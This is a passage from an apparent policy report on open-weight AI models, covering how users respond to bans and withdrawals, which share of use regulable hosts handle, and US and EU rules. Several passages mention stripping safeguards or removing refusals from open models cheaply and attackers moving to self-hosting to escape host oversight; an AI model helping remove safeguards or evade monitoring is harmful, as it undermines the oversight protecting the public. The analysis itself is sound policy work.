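Suppose a researcher follows 100 servers. In the first month, 20 switch to the new version, and the researcher then loses track of another 10 because their internet addresses change. In the second month, 14 of the remaining 70 switch. The estimated share still running the old version is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Treating the 10 missing servers as upgrades would give 56%.

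Suitable data for hosted use already exist in the OpenRouter records that Borri and colleagues licensed. These show which models each user ran each day, so they would allow separate curves for users and tokens, and for open and closed models. Customers who move to another service would count as missing, since the records can't show whether they kept using the old version there.

Self-hosted use is harder to track. Runpod could track versions on the machines it rents out if it linked each customer's deployments over time. For exposed servers, SentinelLABS and Censys have repeatedly observed about 23,000 persistent hosts, and Ollama reports each installed model's name and when it last changed. Researchers could use this data to see how long a particular copy stays installed, but not how often anyone uses it. vLLM's telemetry would cover many more GPUs, but it records only a model's architecture,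 so it might not show a switch from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Laptops and private company servers would still be missing. The only way to include them may be a representative panel of owners who agree to report their installed versions each month.

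## What users do when a hosting channel is closed

When a government bans a service or a company withdraws a model, users can stop doing that work with AI, switch to another model, find another host for the same model, reach the service from another country, or run the model themselves. Researchers can treat bans and withdrawals as natural experiments by comparing affected users with similar users who were not affected. This is difficult because different companies hold the records for each response.

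| Response | Data that would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A customer's tokens fall across all models and stay low | A move to a service that keeps separate records |
| Change model | The same customer's use of other models jumps within days | Ordinary trials of a new release |
| Change host | The same model's requests go to a different host | A gateway's automatic rerouting |
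| Reach the service from abroad | Foreign connections on accounts with domestic payment cards | Business travel |
| Self-host | Former customers rent GPUs or install the weights | A trial that ends after a few days |

A gateway could observe changes of model and host, but not what customers did after disappearing from its logs.

### Methods from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. ChatGPT is proprietary, but research on the block is still a useful guide to studying what users do when they lose access to a service.

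*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined whether people got around Italy's ban, using data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Italians searched Google for VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, more than estimated, though searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose significantly on the first working day of the ban. Programmers' output also recovered quickly, which is consistent with many regaining access.

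*Beyond Code* (2025) used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected users from the change among affected ones. It found that productivity fell by 8.7% among software developers in Italy immediately after the ban. People who evade a ban make its effect look smaller, because they count as affected but have lost nothing. If a share *c* of users keep full access:

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on those who lost access

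If 20% of the Italians had evaded the ban, the average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 10.9% for everyone else. The real share is unknown. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) had no daily data on VPN use, and it notes that many employers forbid VPNs on their devices and networks. It also found that the output and quality of less experienced programmers' work rose at first during the ban, so output is a poor measure of who still had access.

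Italian users could not download ChatGPT's weights, so this research does not cover self-hosting. It probably also overstates how readily companies evade a ban, because a company's agent needs a contract and a billing account as well as a connection.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

On 30 January 2025 the same Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February and resumed them on 28 April. The website and existing copies of the app kept working during the suspension.

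DeepSeek's R1 weights stayed available for download throughout. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue on 29 January, so an Italian company could use the model without sending any data to DeepSeek. There seems to be no published study of how many people did this. App installation counts would show a fall, but some users may have moved to the website or another host.

Early restrictions in the United States covered government devices. LexBlog describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. One order bars state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices and anyone from using it over state wireless networks. An employee could still open the app on a personal phone with a mobile connection, and the state would have no record of it.

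The federal government went further in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated 24 July, and the government published it on 20 October. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, but agencies can request exceptions and national security systems are exempt. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private and personal use is unaffected and that third-party products will be hard to track.

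The wording of these rules determines which responses remain legal. A Senate bill summarised in CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers any application or service developed or provided by High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, or by a company High Flyer owns. An American host running DeepSeek's weights would probably fall outside that definition, so an agency could comply by changing host, whereas under the DHS order it would have to change model.

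The new model could still be Chinese. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress had not passed by October, would ban all models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

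### Three weeks without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

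Fable's customers had fewer options than DeepSeek's users. They could wait or use something else, but they couldn't download the model or switch to an independent host, and a VPN didn't help because Fable was unavailable everywhere.

Vercel reports that Fable's daily volume on its gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level in July, but that nine in ten of the teams using it were new to the model. It's tempting to conclude that most of the original teams had left for good. That depends on how many teams there were before and after, which Vercel doesn't report. Suppose 100 teams used Fable before the suspension:

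| Teams using Fable in July | New teams | Returning teams | Share of the original 100 that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100% |

Even if all the original teams came back, they probably used Fable less than before, since the total volume was the same and the new teams accounted for some of it.

Vercel's figures put a rough upper limit on how much displaced users could have contributed to the growth of open models. Fable reached 13.2% of spending on the gateway in July. Anthropic's average token cost about 2.2 times the gateway's average, and Fable, as a flagship model, presumably cost at least that much. Fable therefore accounted for at most about 6% of July's tokens. Daily traffic was lower in June, so the same volume would have been about 9% of June's tokens.

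Fable was unavailable for 18 full days in June. If all its tokens had gone to open models on those days, open models' share for the month would have risen by less than six points. Their share rose by 18 points between April and June, from 11% to 29%, so the suspension could explain at most about a third of the increase, unless Fable's use would otherwise have grown quickly or the replacement models used many more tokens for the same work.

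The true contribution was probably much smaller. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company had about 32% of the gateway's tokens in June, two points more than in July. This is consistent with many Fable users switching to another Claude model. Z.ai also released GLM 5.2 about four days into the suspension, so some of the growth in open models late that month would have happened anyway. Open models' share kept rising in July, when Fable was available again.

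The suspension made businesses more interested in open models, according to an AFP report summarised in PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026). A company that suddenly loses access to a closed model has good reason to want a backup, but it may test an open one without using it for much work.

Vercel could use its existing records to measure how much the suspension shifted teams to open models. It could track token use by model through July for teams that used Fable before 12 June, and compare it with token use at similar teams that had used only Claude Opus. If open models' share of tokens rose from 10% to 25% among the Fable teams and from 10% to 18% among the others, the suspension's effect would be about seven percentage points.

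### Washington's debate over Chinese open models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived proposals that the Trump administration had considered and dropped the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who did not want to stifle innovation had stopped all the earlier efforts. The table also includes later proposals.

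| Proposal | Whom it would mainly bind | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put more Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Companies supplying American technology to those developers | Administration holding off on DeepSeek |
| Make hosts guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | US companies hosting Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Use supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Depends on the final wording | Not adopted |
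| Ban foreign adversaries' models from federal systems | Federal agencies | Bill not passed |
| Make companies disclose Chinese models on their websites | US companies using them | Under discussion |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommended by two House committee chairmen |

An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The list limits what a foreign company can buy from the United States, as Tom's Hardware explains. Z.ai is already on it under its Chinese name, Zhipu, but American hosts including DeepInfra and Baseten were still selling GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download,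 in October. Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models without a licence, but Z.ai's case suggests that hosts can keep running them, though a listing may frighten off some customers.

The order on host liability would have affected hosted use more. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States, and those providers would have had to accept the risk or drop the models. Thomson Reuters runs a retrained Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure. Whether the order would have covered such companies depends on how the government defined hosting.

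In August, the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release explicitly exempted released open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". It was right that no ban had yet been adopted, but the debate continued. By 20 November, officials were discussing the website disclosures, and it was unclear whether that plan had much support.

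The same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models, which gives some idea of how companies would respond to a ban. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. DoorDash estimated that one, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. These are estimates the company gave investigators rather than observed behaviour, but they suggest that a ban with a long notice period would cause far less disruption than Fable's overnight suspension.

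Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer for its models, so a ban on such payments would not have affected them.

The threat of a ban doesn't seem to have reduced use much. DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter on 3 August, two weeks after Axios reported that momentum for a ban was growing. But OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world, and American companies may have thought a ban unlikely or easy to deal with later. A better test would compare American customers with European ones before and after the Axios report on 20 July.

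### When a host removes a model or blocks a country

No host or gateway seems to have publicly reported where its customers went after it removed an open-weight model. When a host drops a model, a gateway may reroute the requests without the customer noticing.

The nearest well-known case involved closed models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places it didn't support. Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Alibaba, offered free tokens and help with switching, so they evidently expected customers to change model. The offers don't show how many did, or how many kept using OpenAI's models through a foreign company or Microsoft's cloud.

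According to the House investigation, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If DeepSeek's own service closed to foreigners, they could still use American hosts to access the versions it has already released. They would not have this option for later versions if DeepSeek kept those weights private.

### Deterrence and displacement

People who want to close hosting channels argue that most users won't bother to replace them. Renting the smallest practical setup for Kimi K3 costs about $63,000 a month, and someone has to maintain it. Large companies also have lawyers and security staff who would object to evading a closure. DoorDash's answers support this argument, since changing models would be quick for most of its uses.

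The counterargument is that the users of most concern are also the most willing to go to that trouble. The House committees write that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If American hosts refused an attacker like that, the attacker could rent GPUs or use a foreign host. The American hosts, which might have noticed the activity, would then have no records of it.

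Both arguments can be right, because they concern different users. Suppose all of a model's American hosts stop offering it to their 1,000 customers, and 950 switch to another model while 50 start running their own copies. The ban has deterred 95% of customers from using the model. But if each of those 50 used 20 times as many tokens as each of the others, they accounted for just over half of the original traffic, and the hosts can no longer see any of it.

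Fable's suspension is the clearest case of a closure that worked, but it worked only because one company controlled access to the model. Italy's ChatGPT ban is better evidence that users evade closures, although they needed only a VPN to do so, not a server. The DeepSeek restrictions left legal alternatives open from the start, so they are weak evidence either that closures work or that users evade them. None of these cases includes a measurement of users moving to self-hosting.

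Others have proposed rules that would keep hosts involved. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that access to the American market should depend on safety tests for all models, Chinese or not. Another Just Security article also rejects a ban, but argues that the government should act directly against China's AI developers and gather evidence about the models' risks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For large models, hosts are an obvious candidate.

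Hosting services are a poor point of control for small models, because a person who loses hosted access to one can be running it on a laptop that evening. Closing hosts would therefore push more users of small models into self-hosting, while most users of a large model like Kimi K3 would have to switch models or find a host abroad. The agents that are easiest to move where hosts can't observe them are generally the least capable.

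## How much use passes through providers that governments can regulate

A government that wants to know who is using an open-weight model, or to stop someone using it, needs a company it can approach. To count as a regulable provider, the company has to pass four tests:

- The government can identify it.
- It is within the government's legal reach, because it has offices, assets or important customers there.
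- It can tell who its customer is.
- It can tell which model is running, or stop that particular model.

Companies such as Fireworks and DeepInfra, which load the models themselves and bill by the token, usually pass all four, but they are weakest on knowing the customer. A host that receives a request through OpenRouter may see only OpenRouter's account, and a host that supplies a role-play website can identify the website but not its users.

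A GPU rental company usually passes the first three tests but may fail the fourth, because it can't tell which machines run a particular model unless it inspects them or, like Runpod, analyses its logs.

Someone who runs a model on their own laptop or private server isn't a provider. A government could order a bank to report which models its servers run, but it would have to find individual laptop owners before it could order them to report.

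### What American law covers

The United States came closest to a general rule on identifying cloud customers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who train large AI models. Foreign resellers would also have had to check identities. According to Lawfare, the government could have forced a provider to close a malicious customer's account.

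The proposal's identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order, and its reports on AI training were based on a 2023 order. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to legal notes on CustomsMobile. The 2021 order remained, but Commerce seems never to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the proposal as unfinished in 2025, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still treated it as unfinished in 2026.

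Even a final rule might not have covered most hosting of open models. The 2021 order covers services on which customers can run software that the provider hasn't chosen in advance. That includes GPU rental, but probably not the sale of tokens from a model that Fireworks has already loaded. The identity checks would then have applied to GPU rental companies, which often don't know which model a customer is running, but not to hosts that load the model themselves. VOVE ID, which has a commercial interest in identity checks, interprets the coverage more broadly.

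Later measures concern Chinese companies' access to American chips. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but it was still in a Senate committee in June. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

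The Commerce Department has meanwhile used its existing power over chip exports. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some export licences depend on the buyer checking its customers' identities. It also required applicants to list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is headquartered there. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to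 Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The DeepSeek service of February 2025 averaged 1,814 H800s, which have the same score, so it would have been at more than twice the threshold. The 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3 are at about 4% of the threshold.

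The rule mainly affects open models hosted by Chinese companies. If Moonshot rented a large cluster in Malaysia to serve users abroad, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. The rule would not affect an American host running Moonshot's weights for American users, because it depends on where the data centre's customer is headquartered, not on which model the customer runs.

No general American rule seems to require hosts to tell the government which open models they run. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI disclaims any authority to license the development or distribution of models. But Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official did not rule out later action on open models. The House Homeland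 Security Committee and the House's China committee found that much American use of Chinese open models is hard to track, and titled one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running".

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the developer that places a model on the EU market. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would exceed that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token.

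A company that modifies a model can also become a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original, and limit the new provider's duties to the modification. Cursor used about three times as much computation to train Composer 2 as went into the base model, so it would be well over the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals by editing its weights uses hardly any computation and would stay far below it.

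A host that sells access to unmodified GLM 5.3 seems to have no duties of its own under the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. The Act also doesn't require the host to identify customers or measure usage. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that wouldn't remove copies people had already installed.

### An estimate by channel

There is no widely known estimate of the hosted share of open-weight use. The table gives rough figures for use outside China in autumn 2026, in trillions of tokens a day. Where no company publishes a figure, the numbers are guesses.

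| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hosts | 40 | 80 | 200 | Fireworks alone had over 40 in July, and probably at least 76 by November |
| American clouds' catalogues | 5 | 40 | 150 | Guess; the middle case equals Fireworks in July |
| European hosts | 1 | 10 | 40 | Guess, given Nebius's revenue from hosting |
| Chinese companies serving customers abroad | 2 | 15 | 50 | OpenRouter sent them at most about 13 for three leading models in November |
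| Rented GPUs | 2.4 | 12 | 60 | Half of the vLLM calculation below |
| Companies' own servers | 2.4 | 12 | 60 | The other half |
| Personal devices | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.3 | The earlier estimate of local use |

The figures for rented GPUs and companies' servers are based on the 500,000 GPUs that vLLM's developers counted in spring. The middle case assumes that self-hosters run half of those GPUs at 1% of vLLM's benchmark speed, with ten input tokens for each output token. The low case assumes they run a tenth of the GPUs, and the high case assumes they run all of them at 2.5% of the benchmark speed.

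The middle figures add up to about 170 trillion tokens a day. Menlo's estimate of 97 trillion for September is of the same order of magnitude, though it covers only companies.

The next table counts only hosts, clouds and developers' own services, and assigns each to the government of its home country. The worldwide column also includes 88 trillion tokens a day for China, which is half of the June total from the industry ministry's institute. Open models' real share of that total may be lower. The table treats all 88 trillion as use that Beijing can regulate.

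| Governments acting | Share of open-weight tokens outside China | Share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 6% | 4% |
| China alone | 9% | 40% |
| United States alone | 70% | 46% |
| United States and EU | 76% | 50% |
| United States, EU and China | 85% | 90% |

Outside China, the US government alone could therefore regulate most of the use that the three governments could regulate together. The EU's 6% understates its power, because American hosts must follow European law to keep their European customers. The US figure of 70% also leaves out the government's power over American gateways that pass requests to Chinese services.

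The estimate depends most on how much companies self-host. With the high figures for rented GPUs and companies' own servers, and middle values for everything else, the three governments' share outside China falls from 85% to 54%. With the low figures, it rises to 96%. If every assumption is wrong in the same direction, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 99%. If GPU rental companies classified their customers' models, the middle estimate would rise from 85% to 92%.

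### Counting copies, and large models against small ones

Almost none of the installed copies of open-weight models are on hosts' machines, because one hosted copy can serve thousands of customers. Ollama alone had 8.9 million monthly users in July. Even if all hosts and clouds together ran 50,000 deployments, that would equal only about 0.6% of Ollama's user count. If each of Runpod's 500,000 customers also ran a language model, that would add about 6%. These percentages are rough because Ollama's figure counts users, not local copies.

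Probably about 90% of the largest agent models' tokens pass through providers that governments can regulate, because few customers own the hardware to run these models or have a reason to rent it.

The share for models small enough for one ordinary GPU is much less certain. If such models account for all use on personal devices, half of the tokens on rented GPUs and companies' servers, and 5% of hosted tokens, providers that pass all four tests would handle about 35% of small-model tokens. If small models had 20% of hosted tokens instead, the figure would be about 68%. In both cases, the share for large models would be slightly above 90%.

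### Cloud companies as a control point

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, argues for regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power. It proposes that these companies keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by cutting customers off. Banks do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

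The paper focuses on the biggest AI developers, but its argument also applies fairly well to hosts of open models. A handful of companies probably process most of the tokens, and they already know which model answers each request. Requiring hosts to publish monthly totals by model and version would answer many questions about open-weight use without anyone reading a prompt. The totals would also show how long superseded versions stay in use on hosted services.

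Stricter rules might send customers abroad. Companies responding to the 2024 proposal warned that identity checks would lead honest AI developers to choose foreign providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Open weights make this easier because customers can find the same model at a host in another country. The United States could respond by putting conditions on the chips that foreign data centres buy, as the November rule suggests, but this would work only while those data centres depend on American chips.

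Resellers make customers harder to identify. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to Fireworks can identify Fireworks but not the companies buying its tokens, and one of those companies may run a chatbot for thousands of people. The November rule requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That may reveal a Chinese parent company, but it won't identify a chatbot's users. A customer might also stay below the computing threshold by dividing its work among several data centres, though it would have to keep them separate because the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one.

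The trade group i2Coalition (2024) said the 2024 proposal was too broad in scope and that there was little evidence it would work. Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring than to identity checks. A host can check a passport without seeing what the customer does, but to detect misuse by an agent it may have to examine prompts, which often contain a company's source code. The leak of prompts at Together AI shows that storing records is also risky.

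Identity checks also do little against capable attackers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. Verifying the real owners of those accounts would not have kept the hackers out.

The small share of use that hosts never see may matter most for misuse. In the middle estimate, personal devices process less than 1% of open-weight tokens outside China, but that is still 1.4 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 1.3 million agent tasks the size of the hypothetical bug fix. If one in 10,000 of those tasks were malicious, there would be about 130 malicious tasks a day that no host could see. The models that fit on personal devices would fail at many of the harder malicious tasks.

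Rented GPUs are probably the more serious gap, because they can run the strongest open models. An attacker who needs Kimi K3 for one day could rent eight B300s for about $2,100. A rule could require rental companies to verify anyone who rents eight or more such GPUs at once, and to find out which model the customer runs. The rule would exempt hobbyists with a single GPU, so it would also miss anyone using one GPU to run a small model with its refusals removed.
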